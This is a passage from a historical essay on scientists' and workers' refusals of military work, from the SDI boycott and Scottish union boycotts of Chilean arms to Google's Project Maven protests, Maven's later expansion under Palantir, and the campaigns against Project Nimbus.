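Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had deep concerns about SDI's goals himself, objected to the boycott in 1987. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that academics rightly judge one another's work on its merit, but do harm when they also judge which causes are just and press colleagues to choose research accordingly. In a department where most professors have signed the boycott, a junior physicist who wants SDI money may need their votes for a permanent post.

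The organisers had already partly answered this in the pledge, arguing that SDI money itself threatened academic freedom because secrecy and export controls might come with it. They also relied on persuasion. Some SDI opponents at Cornell first wanted to ban the research from campus but dropped the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do SDI work. Vera Kistiakowsky, who circulated the pledge at MIT, did not want to harass people who had declined to sign.

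In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, a published reply to Ruina, Siekevitz added that politics already shaped research funding, so scientists should be free to resist it and to tell others they were doing so. Siekevitz agreed with Ruina that organised resistance could damage universities, but thought an uncontrolled arms race far more dangerous.

Ruina's objection has more force against a ban, which would stop willing researchers, than against the pledge, which bound only the people who signed it. In October 1985 a large majority of the faculty at Tufts University voted for such a ban on SDI research on campus. The administration did not forbid faculty research of any kind, so it refused to enforce the vote.

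Other critics thought it wrong to boycott research before anyone knew its results. John Hughes, a former Reagan administration official, argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Against research?* that a later president would decide whether to build anything, and that even an imperfect defence might be worth having. Many physicists shared part of this view. In a 1986 telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, respondents opposed deploying SDI systems by 62 to 23 per cent, but favoured basic laboratory research on them by 77 to 21 per cent. The Cornell physicist David Mermin replied to such arguments that SDI differed from ordinary sources of money because Congress would take every application as a scientific endorsement.

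### The letter from industrial and government laboratories

The pledge suited professors, who mostly choose which grants to seek. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, explained that staff in company and government laboratories had little control over where their funding came from. They might have had to resign to keep a promise not to work on SDI.

Hohenberg and thirteen others therefore organised a letter to Congress. The letter (Anderson, Backus and colleagues 1986) went to colleagues on 12 March, and the final version is dated 19 June. The sponsors included current or former staff of AT&T, IBM, NASA, and the Brookhaven, Argonne and Los Alamos laboratories. Only people who worked or had worked at an industrial or government laboratory could sign. The organisers promised to make every effort to prevent anyone from attributing views to the signers beyond those in the text.

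About 2,100 scientists and engineers from more than 130 laboratories signed the letter, making it one of the broadest examples of cross-company action before the AI disputes. They wrote that SDI could not achieve its goal in the foreseeable future, and asked Congress to limit it to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research". They also wanted to correct the impression, which they blamed on the administration, that technical experts almost unanimously supported SDI.

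The signers did not threaten to withhold their labour, so their employers did not risk losing it. This made the letter safer to sign. The letter also gave Congress the opinion of people at laboratories that might do the work. Two senators, the Republican Daniel Evans and the Democrat J. Bennett Johnston, sent it to all their colleagues with a covering letter, which noted that it would have been far easier for the signers to say nothing.

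### Technical testimony from inside and outside

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had worked on computer-controlled weapons and did not object to missile defence in principle. He concluded that an effective shield was unlikely and a trustworthy one impossible. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had already been criticising military computing on technical grounds. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group back to 1981.

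Parnas accepted that his resignation would not stop SDI, but argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it could not produce a trustworthy shield refused to work on it. But SDI had enough capable people who disagreed with him or did not mind, so it could continue without those who refused. His resignation probably had more effect as testimony, since opponents in Congress could cite an expert who had given up well-paid work on the programme because he thought it would fail.

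The American Physical Society published a study of lasers and particle beams, known as directed-energy weapons, on 23 April 1987. Five of the study panel's seventeen members came from American weapons laboratories. The panel concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to find out whether such weapons could work against missiles. It kept much closer to physics than the organisers of the boycott did. *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton's history of the boycott, examines how the organisers crossed the boundary between science and politics.

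The study made front-page news, according to Physics Today's *APS Star Wars study given prominent coverage in US press*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objected in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the panel had ignored interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, the technology most likely to be ready in the 1990s. This was a fair point about the study's scope, but other experts also had doubts about early deployment. In March 1987, Johnston and Senator William Proxmire released a report, based on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers, which found that a near-term system would destroy at most 16 per cent of incoming Soviet warheads.

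### What Congress did with the budget

The signers wanted to persuade Congress as well as to avoid taking part in SDI themselves, so Congress's budget decisions are a fairer test of the pledge than SDI's ability to recruit. The table shows Defense Department funds for SDI in billions of dollars. The amounts received up to 1987 and the request for 1988 are from the Congressional Budget Office. The amount received in 1988 is estimated from the budget of Ionson's office, which was 3 per cent of the total.

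| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | about 3.6 | 69% |

In 1984, before the pledge existed, Congress cut the SDI request for 1985 by more than a fifth. If it had gone on granting 78 per cent of each request, SDI would have received roughly $500 million more in each of 1987 and 1988. That is a rough upper limit on the combined effect of the pledge, the laboratory letter and all the other new pressures. Even this may be too high, because Congress might have granted a smaller share anyway as the requests grew.

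Money was one of those other pressures. The Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* (1985) reported that SDI had spent only 2.5 per cent of its 1985 funds five months into the year. Representative Norman Dicks expected opponents to argue that this made it a prime target for cuts at a time of large federal deficits, an argument that did not depend on the boycott.

Congress also had reason for caution over arms control. Many opponents feared that SDI would break the ABM Treaty, and by 1987 Congress was trying to restrict SDI's tests as well as its budget. Many people who had not joined the boycott also criticised SDI on technical grounds. The physicists' study appeared too late to affect any budget before 1988.

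Some testimony suggests that the boycott mattered. In late 1985 James Abrahamson, the general in charge of SDI, dismissed its scientific opponents as "only a few diehards". A year later he complained that the opponents were signing people up and "having a lot of impact". Abrahamson had no reason to exaggerate their success, though he was talking about support for SDI, not delays to its research. A congressional aide who worked on SDI could not say how much of the decline in support was due to the boycott, but thought that the steady stream of scientific criticism had influenced Congress and the public.

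Public opinion changed little in the pledge's first months. In a CBS News and New York Times poll, the share of Americans who thought the system could work fell from 62 per cent in January 1985 to 58 per cent in November. Congress became more sceptical than the voters, but it kept the programme growing, and SDI received about two and a half times as much money in 1988 as in 1985.

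## What happened when unions refused arms work?

Most of the scientists who boycotted Star Wars acted without a union. A union can bargain for its members, pay them during a strike and ask members at other companies to refuse the same work. In Britain in the 1970s, engine repairers in Scotland used their unions to refuse a job for Chile's air force, and workers at an aerospace company drew up a plan to make civilian products instead of weapons.

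### The engines at East Kilbride

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, and Hawker Hunter jets fired rockets into the presidential palace. Rolls-Royce overhauled the jets' engines at East Kilbride, near Glasgow. Three days after the coup, the factory's shop stewards, the union members' elected representatives, passed a resolution condemning it. According to *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!*, Jones's history based on union archives, a communist proposed the motion and a steward with right-wing leanings seconded it.

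In March 1974 an inspector named Bob Fulton saw on the card for his next job that the engine belonged to the Chilean air force. He refused the job as a Christian. His colleague Stuart Barr wrote "black", the union term for work that members must not touch, on the engine's main parts. Fulton, Barr and two other former stewards told The Herald in 2018 that the fitters then left the engine alone.

The factory's works committee, which represented several unions, made one man's refusal official, so that it applied to about 3,000 people, all of them union members. They set the Chilean engines aside and got on with other jobs, so nobody lost pay. Managers warned of lawsuits and lost orders but punished no one. The Chilean contract was worth only £70,000 a year to Rolls-Royce.

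Most of the workers belonged to the Amalgamated Union of Engineering Workers (AUEW), which had 1.2 million members. In May its national executive told all 2,700 branches not to work on weapons for Chile. In September, after requests from the government and Rolls-Royce, the executive ordered the East Kilbride workers to finish the overhauls. It could have removed the stewards from their posts if they had disobeyed. Fulton still refused. Others reassembled the engines with loose bolts, packed them without protection against corrosion and left them in the yard.

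The boycott now depended mainly on the Transport and General Workers' Union (TGWU), whose members moved goods by road. In 1975 four of the eight engines were secretly moved to a warehouse in nearby Paisley. A TGWU official threatened to disrupt the haulier's other business, but those four engines eventually reached Chile. The other four stayed outdoors. When managers found severe corrosion in 1977 and asked for repairs, the workers refused again.

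In July 1978 the government granted export licences, and in August a Scottish court confirmed that Chile owned the engines. Lawyers told the stewards that people might lose their jobs for refusing to load them, but that a picket might be contempt of court and lead to prison. A meeting of 1,500 workers voted unanimously not to help remove the engines, but decided not to obstruct the removal. At four in the morning on 26 August, during the factory's annual holiday, two lorries with false number plates arrived with a sheriff and took away the engines, which had been idle for almost four and a half years.

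### How much did Chile's air force lose?

Claims about how much the boycott damaged the Chilean air force vary widely. *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (Bustos Sierra, 2015) makes the best-known claim in its title, and STUC, Scotland's trade union federation, repeats it. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) raises the share from half to "most". According to The Herald, a Chilean general admits in Bustos Sierra's later film about the boycott that for a time the regime had no planes that could fly. Culture Matters' review of the film, *Nae Pasaran*, describes the former air force chief's admission more cautiously, as a significant effect on the force's capabilities.

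A general who served the dictatorship had little reason to flatter the workers, so his admission deserves some weight. But a Hawker Hunter has one engine, so losing the eight engines could directly ground only about eight jets. If the boycott grounded half the air force, it must also have left other jets without servicing. That is possible if, as Jacobin reports, no other plant in the world serviced these engines. But in 1974 there was talk of a Rolls-Royce subsidiary in Brazil taking over the contract.

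Chile would have lost its servicing at East Kilbride even if the workers had given in. In May 1974 the prime minister recommended that Rolls-Royce give Chile three months' notice to end the contract. The Chile Solidarity Campaign, a British group, credited the boycott with this decision. If the group was right, the workers may have harmed the Chilean air force more by influencing the government than by holding on to eight engines.

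The effect on the engines is clearer. Four were late and four came back corroded. Six weeks after the removal, Chile's air force announced that the engines were in service. The Herald reports that this was untrue, and Bustos Sierra later found one of them in a Chilean scrapyard. On the scale used in this history, this counts as delaying or reducing the military's work.

### Why the shipyards kept working

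The AUEW had much less success with Britain's larger arms contracts for Chile, worth about £50 million, which covered two frigates, two submarines and a destroyer's refit. In May 1974 the 500 engineers at the Scott Lithgow shipyard on the Clyde voted unanimously to keep building the submarines, against their union's instructions. A steward said refusing would put hundreds of people out of work. The East Kilbride workers could set one engine aside and work on another, but a shipyard might have no other work for months or years.

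Jones concludes that workers boycotted Chile almost only where this did not threaten their jobs. One exception was 600 unemployed seamen in Liverpool who turned down work with a shipping company. Links between ports helped the boycott a little. Engineers on the Tyne finished refitting the destroyer, but TGWU members at Rosyth at first refused to supply it and then loaded only a minimum of stores and water. They warned other ports that it would come for ammunition, and AUEW members at Portsmouth refused to work on it.

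### The Lucas Plan

Workers at Lucas Aerospace looked for a way to oppose arms production without losing their jobs. The company made aircraft systems, and about half of its output was military. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) traces their plan to the loss of some 5,000 jobs between 1970 and 1975. Stewards from thirteen sites and several unions had begun meeting in 1969 as a "combine" committee. They all had the same employer, but they faced coordination problems similar to those of cross-company action.

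In November 1974 about 33 of them met the industry secretary, Tony Benn, who encouraged them to write a corporate plan. Each site sent ideas through its steward, and the committee reviewed them at quarterly meetings. In January 1976 it published a plan of about 200 pages describing 150 products, including kidney dialysis machines, energy-saving heat pumps, a vehicle for children with spina bifida, and a bus that could also run on railway lines. The archive MayDay Rooms also lists wind turbines and hybrid power packs. The committee wanted to protect jobs if military orders fell, and it called cuts in defence spending "inevitable and desirable".

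Lucas's managers rejected the plan within months. They replied that military aircraft were socially useful because the country needed defending, and they expected military orders to bring in about £200 million over ten years. They also refused to recognise the committee and said they would discuss such matters only through the established union procedures.

Benn had moved to another department by then, and the remaining industry ministers also referred the committee back to the official unions. One of them, Les Huckfield, argued that a large-scale change to civilian production would take about five years and entering new markets would require heavy investment. He did not want new jobs at Lucas to put other workers out of work. The Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which insisted on handling all contact between engineering unions and ministers, then decided in 1978 that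 its constitution barred it from recognising combine committees. The stewards had spent years asking the company, the government and the confederation for talks, but none of them had to negotiate with the stewards.

The plan itself also had weaknesses. In a 1982 review in the magazine Marxism Today, cited by McLoughlin, Grahame Thompson objected that products could be technically sound and useful without being commercially viable. He thought the committee should have concentrated on a few that would sell. The stewards had asked Lucas for staff and materials to develop their ideas, but the company had refused.

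The committee was exhausted by the time Margaret Thatcher's government took office in 1979, and Lucas could then act more directly against the unions. The company dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the committee's leaders, in 1981. He became technology director of the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public body that invested in local industry. Other members had helped set up a research centre for alternative products at a London polytechnic. The plan gave peace campaigners a practical example of how arms factories might change, but Lucas kept making military equipment.

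### Dockers and arms cargo

Dockers have to load weapons that travel by sea, and one union may represent dockers at many ports and companies. In 1978 a member of the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) found American military supplies for Chile on a San Francisco pier, and the union refused to load them. Cole (2025), in *Scrap Iron Becomes Bullets*, calls the boycott successful and credits the union and its allies in Congress with helping to turn American policy against aid to Chile. He does not say what happened to the supplies after the union stopped them at that pier, so they may have reached Chile later by another route.

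The same union had a long history of such refusals. Cherny, in *On the Docks with Herb Mills*, lists refusals to handle scrap iron bound for Italy in 1936 and for Japan in 1938. San Francisco dockers refused Japan-bound cargo several dozen times over the next few years, which suggests that exporters kept trying to ship it.

In May 2019 dockers in Genoa went on strike rather than load electricity generators, which they believed were for military use, onto the Saudi ship Bahri Yanbu. The ship left without the generators, but it was already carrying weapons from another port. The strike at least delayed the generators, but their owner could still try another port. By 2025 Genoa's dockers were trying to prevent such rerouting. Cole reports that they were working with dockers in Marseille, Piraeus, Barcelona, Gothenburg, Tangier and other ports on a boycott of Israeli cargo. The ILWU stayed out,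 after its members failed to pass a resolution of solidarity with Palestine at their 2024 convention.

Dockers in southern Africa blocked an arms shipment more completely in 2008. *No Justice, No Ships Get Loaded* describes a ship that reached Durban carrying mortars, rocket-propelled grenades and three million rounds of ammunition for Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe. Durban's dockers refused to unload it, workers in several other ports did the same, and the ship returned to China with its cargo. Zimbabwe has no coast, so it depended on its neighbours' ports for anything that came by sea.

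People who think elected governments should control arms exports have good reason to worry about this power. Britain's cabinet decided in 1974 to honour existing contracts with Chile and sign no new ones, and the East Kilbride workers obstructed part of that decision. Such boycotts can also serve different sides in politics. During the Cold War, dockers on the American East Coast refused to handle Soviet and Chinese shipping. Defenders can answer that the workers withheld only their own labour and left the government free to find someone else, as the Chileans did when they sent the lorries. That answer is weaker when a union also threatens a haulier willing to do the job.

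### What carries over to software?

Software workers lack the dockers' main advantage, because a company can copy a finished AI model onto a military network without sending it past a picket. The company may need only a few willing staff to do so, and the copy will not deteriorate if engineers stop working on it.

East Kilbride is a closer parallel to military AI work than the docks because its workers did maintenance. Armed forces that use an AI system will want security fixes, new versions and help adapting it to their needs. If engineers at every capable supplier refused that work, the system would gradually fall behind. A model that runs on its maker's servers is easier to cut off, since the maker can end access. But managers control those servers, and they can transfer a reluctant engineer's permissions to someone else much faster than Rolls-Royce could remove six tonnes of engines.

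Software engineers could also copy the East Kilbride workers by refusing military tasks while doing the rest of their jobs. They would need no strike fund unless their employer stopped paying them. In a full strike, paying 1,000 people even $1,000 a week for three months would cost about $13 million. Well-paid engineers may have savings, but savings would not protect those on work visas.

Protection from dismissal is harder to reproduce. If Rolls-Royce had dismissed Fulton, it would have risked a dispute with the whole factory. Some American dockers can cite safety instead, and in 2010 an arbitrator sided with ILWU members who had done so when they refused to cross a picket against an Israeli ship. Most AI employees have no union, although some at Google DeepMind in London have campaigned for one. The Herald reports that British employment law would now make the East Kilbride boycott impossible,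 and American law restricts secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on a company other than its members' employer.

Engineers can easily form links between companies by messaging colleagues at competitors, but it is harder to build an organisation that employers must deal with and that can call on members elsewhere to act. Such an organisation also gives a government another set of leaders to pressure, as the East Kilbride workers found when their own union ordered them back to work on the engines.

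## Why did Google's employees win in 2018, and why did the win not spread or last?

Google's employees had no union in 2018 but persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract. It was part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, gave the first public account of Google's role. It describes software that would find up to 38 kinds of object in the footage and could track people coming and going. Human analysts would then review the images the software flagged. The military had reportedly used Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

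### How the staff found out

Google joined the project in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a Google sales executive assuring colleagues that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. When Google's involvement became public, the company said it was supplying open-source tools for "non-offensive uses only". But an internal timeline showed its engineers working closely with the military to improve the product, including the screens analysts would use.

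Some employees objected almost as soon as Google signed the contract. An organiser using the pseudonym Kim told the writer and technology worker Ben Tarnoff that they first complained through official channels and to Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business. When that failed, they described the project on the company's internal social network. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract only in February 2018.

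The objectors then wrote an open letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About 100 people signed on the first night, and the total passed 1,000 within a day. At a staff meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had beyond asking questions there. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being allowed to ask was their voice. Kim thought this answer helped the campaign, and roughly 1,500 more people signed that day and the next.

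The letter had nearly 4,000 signatures by mid-May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported the first resignations, and Tarnoff puts the final number at nearly 5,000. The first 4,000 were only about 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff. Most reports say about a dozen people resigned, though Tarnoff says dozens.

In May, academics supported the employees with an open letter published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. The signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google's co-founder Larry Page. Kim believed the letter put heavy pressure on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was also Google Cloud's chief AI scientist.

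On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her promise of "no follow-on to Maven". The campaigners had wanted Google to stop at once. Google also did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, as The Intercept (2018) reported that day.

### Why management gave way

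Google could easily afford to lose the contract. Greene had told staff that it was worth $9 million, but according to the leaked emails it was worth $15 million over 18 months, and the work was expected to bring in $250 million a year eventually. Even $250 million was about 0.2 per cent of the $111 billion 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Pentagon did not threaten to punish Google for leaving, and Google kept pursuing the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a cloud-computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

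The connection with JEDI made the decision harder, because executives had described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. It also angered employees, who had heard that Maven was a one-off project. They learned otherwise in April, which Kim said damaged managers' credibility as much as anything the campaign did.

Press leaks made it difficult for managers to recover that trust. On 8 June Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million figure was wrong. She said she had not corrected it sooner because she expected the correction to leak and set off more news stories. The Intercept had published the true figures on 31 May, the day before she announced that Google would leave Maven. The timing suggests that the leak influenced the decision, although managers may already have made it.

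Some executives had worried about the contract from the start. In a September 2017 email, Li warned colleagues that the press might accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons, and urged them to protect the company's image. The email does not show whether she thought the work was wrong.

A small group of engineers had more direct influence. Early in 2018, nine programmers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed such features to compete for sensitive military contracts. BNN Bloomberg's sources disagree on whether Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, postponed the feature or the engineers only reduced its scope. Some of the sources credited the refusal with setting off the larger protests. The feature was not very difficult technically, so Google could have given the job to other engineers. The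 nine had influence much more because colleagues admired them and Hölzle listened to them than because their skills were scarce.

It is harder to tell how much managers' fear of losing staff or recruits mattered. A dozen resignations could not seriously weaken a company with roughly 80,000 employees, but managers did not know how many more people would leave. The academics' letter may also have worried them, since several of its signers taught computer science at Stanford, near Google's headquarters. In Google's annual staff survey for 2018, confidence in Pichai and his team fell by 18 percentage points to 74 per cent, according to Fortune. That survey also followed walkouts over sexual harassment, so Maven can explain only part of the fall.

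On this evidence, Google gave way mainly because the contract was small and defending it had become embarrassing. Those conditions might not exist at another company, or at Google when more money was at stake.

### What the AI Principles promised

On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which Google described as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. They ruled out four kinds of AI:

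- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

This was much narrower than the ban on warfare technology that employees had requested. In the same document, Google promised to continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the principles would have prohibited Maven. Google alone decided what the words meant, and it could have argued that software for labelling video was not mainly intended to injure anyone and that drone surveillance broke no accepted norm.

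### Attempts to spread the refusal

In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition, a network that helped employees of different companies to organise, started a petition called *Tech should not be in the business of war*. The organisers asked Google to break its contract and Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to stay out of military work. They declared the petition successful on 1 June, when it had 332 signatures, although only Google had conceded anything.

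Any supporter could sign the petition, and it did not show where signers worked. This protected them, but it also meant that Amazon's managers could not tell whether five or 200 of the signers were Amazon employees.

The arguments that worked at Google were also hard to use elsewhere. Google's employees anticipated the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were working with the Pentagon too, and answered that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its place in billions of people's lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018). This argument may have persuaded Google's managers, but it gave Amazon's managers no reason to follow them.

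Kim expected one company's refusal to encourage workers at others, and protests did spread. Fortune (2019) reported that employees of Amazon and Microsoft had demanded that their companies stop serving Palantir, a data-analysis company that worked for the US Army and immigration authorities. In June 2018 Amazon employees also wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking him to stop selling face-recognition software to police forces. Amazon kept selling it, and in October Bezos said that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Amazon did suspend police use of the software in June 2020, but the nationwide protests then under way over the police killing of George Floyd are a more likely cause than the employees' letter.

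In February 2019, Microsoft employees protested against a $479 million contract to adapt the company's HoloLens headset for soldiers. The headset overlays computer images on the wearer's view, and the Army wanted it to make troops more lethal. Some of the engineers had developed it believing it would help architects and surgeons. The employees asked Microsoft to cancel the contract and stop developing weapons technology. Within days the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions.

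Microsoft had prepared for such a dispute in October 2018, when its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would keep supplying the armed forces and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. This helped individuals avoid taking part, but also made them less likely to resign or stop the project. The protesters replied that employees could not make that choice without knowing how the military would use their work. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy up to $21.9 billion worth of Microsoft's headsets over ten years. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and Congress withheld most of the money for the next purchase, so technical faults held the project back more than the protest did.

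Microsoft and Amazon also had more to lose than Google. Both already ran separate cloud services that the government had approved for secret data, so they were well placed to win JEDI. Google's doubts about military work improved their chances, just as one firm's refusal helped its rival in the two-firm example.

Google's employees were unusually active as well. For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153, with more at Google than at Microsoft. Reported actions at both companies peaked in the late 2010s, though Abdalla cautions that the later fall may partly reflect what newspapers chose to cover.

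### What researchers promised in the KAIST boycott and the weapons pledge

Researchers outside the large companies also acted in 2018. In April, 50 of them announced a boycott of the Korean university KAIST. They said they would not visit it, host its staff or contribute to its research projects until its president assured them that its new defence centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. He gave that assurance almost immediately, and they ended the boycott within days.

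Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* calls the boycott successful. The signers had asked for something specific that one person could grant, and each of them could stop collaborating without an employer's permission. The demand was also easy to meet since KAIST, according to its president, had never intended to build such weapons. The boycott secured a public commitment, but the centre stayed open, and the boycott may not have changed any research.

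In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the pledge on lethal autonomous weapons that Jeff Dean and thousands of others signed. The signers promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using weapons that kill without a human decision. The academics supporting Google's employees had asked the company for almost the same promise two months earlier.

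The KAIST boycott required immediate action and had a clear end. The pledge had no end date, and most signers had to do nothing unless somebody asked them to work on such a weapon. It would not have obliged anyone to leave Maven, because analysts reviewed the software's results and people decided whether to strike. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, also signed the pledge as an organisation.

### Maven after Google

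Google's announcement gave the Pentagon nine months to move the work before the contract ended. The Pentagon had also allocated another $100 million to Maven in April 2018, while Google's employees were protesting. By March 2019 The Intercept (2019) was linking Maven to Anduril, a new weapons company. Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Palantir stepped in shortly after Google withdrew.

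The table compares Google's contract with Palantir's later Maven awards, as listed in *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026).

| Year | Supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google, through ECS Federal | $15 million over 18 months |
| 2024 | Palantir | $480 million over five years |
| 2024 | Palantir | About $100 million more |
| 2025 | Palantir | Up to $795 million more |

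Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they made the last increase because they expected many more military users. The system had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that the number has since reached about 80,000, relying on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. By March 2026 every regional command of the US military was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo that month, the Pentagon gave Maven a permanent place in the defence budget.

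Maven also does far more than in 2018. It combines drone video with many other sources, suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike a target, and lets the user order the strike from the same screen. CSIS reports that American forces used it to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Since late 2024 it has used Anthropic's language model, Claude, so the programme that Google's employees rejected came to depend on another AI company.

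On the scale used in this history, the refused work was displaced. It may have been delayed while other companies took over, but probably not for long, given the long notice and the number of willing suppliers. Amazon had competed for the original contract and was already running some of Maven's computing.

### Google's return to military work

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. The missing certifications alone probably ruled Google out of parts of the contract. The nine engineers may have contributed to this by refusing to build the air gap.

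Google's withdrawal hardly affected the Pentagon, because Microsoft won the contract in 2019. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal dispute with Amazon. In December 2022 it divided the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Google had returned to large-scale defence computing while its 2018 principles were still in force.

Google also made it harder for employees to organise. The Maven campaigners had used its internal social network to publicise the contract, a mailing list to share news, and an internal meme site to mock executives. In August 2019 the company issued rules that discouraged political arguments at work. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that Google later closed many mailing lists and the social network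 itself. In the same article, a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know about a 2026 letter against a new Pentagon contract. Dismissals, including those of employees who protested against Project Nimbus in 2024, also made open dissent riskier.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of prohibited uses of AI, which had included weapons and surveillance. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, although he had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. Removing the list did not break that pledge, but it lifted a company restriction on work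 that might.

The employees had won a policy they could not enforce. The principles were not part of a staff contract or a law, and no outside body had to approve changes to them. Google could abandon them once its leaders wanted more defence work and employees had fewer ways to resist.

### Did Google's exit weaken democratic defence?

Robert Work, who set up Maven when he was deputy defence secretary, complained that the protesters had not considered the American and allied lives it might save. People who agree with him can add that an elected government had decided to use AI, and that a small minority of one company's staff deprived it of some of the best engineers available. They can also argue that the protesters misunderstood the project. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that Maven's algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. A former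 Google employee told the Center that when colleagues heard about drones, they quickly began to imagine targeted killing.

The claim that Google's exit weakened American defence is partly at odds with the claim that it failed to stop the technology. If other companies soon did the work equally well, the country's defence lost little. A large loss would mean that the employees constrained the military more than Maven's later growth suggests. Critics can still argue that the Pentagon had worse software for a time, or fewer companies to choose from, and that nobody benefited.

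The academics who supported the employees worried more about what Maven would become than about what it did in 2018. They predicted that its image recognition could become a basis for automatically identifying targets, and that commanders would be tempted to reduce human review. The first prediction has come true. CSIS says that analysts are still responsible for checking the labels, so the second has not fully come true, but a system that produces targets much faster leaves less time for each check. The employees therefore had good reason to doubt Google's assurance that the work was "non-offensive".

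Defenders can also question how democratic the original decision was. Google and the Pentagon kept the company's role secret, so voters could not debate it, and most of the staff did not know about it either. An elected government has the right to choose its weapons, but that does not oblige any particular company to make them. Many of the protesters came from countries where American forces had fought, and Peter Asaro, who co-wrote the academics' letter, asked whether a company with users worldwide should strengthen one country's military. These arguments justify declining to take part, but they do not rebut the charge that the military then got the same capability from a supplier whose staff were less likely to object.

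## What did the campaigns against Israeli military contracts achieve?

In 2021, while Google's 2018 principles were still in force, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government, including its armed forces. Employees of the two companies campaigned against it together. Microsoft had lost the competition for Nimbus but sold the Israeli military other services, and some of its employees began a similar campaign. The Nimbus contract has not visibly changed, but in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit.

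### The joint letter against Nimbus

On 12 October 2021 The Guardian published an open letter in which employees of Google and Amazon asked both companies to leave Nimbus and cut their ties with the Israeli military. Common Dreams (2021) reported that nearly 100 Google employees and more than 300 Amazon employees had signed when the letter appeared. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Common Dreams also reported that by the next day the total had passed 500, and more than 40 outside organisations had launched a campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, to support the signers.

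The letter's signers were anonymous, but separate counts for each company showed managers roughly how many of their employees objected. Google and Amazon had already signed the contract that May, so the employees were asking them to break an agreement, which is harder than turning one down.

### What the contract lets Israel do

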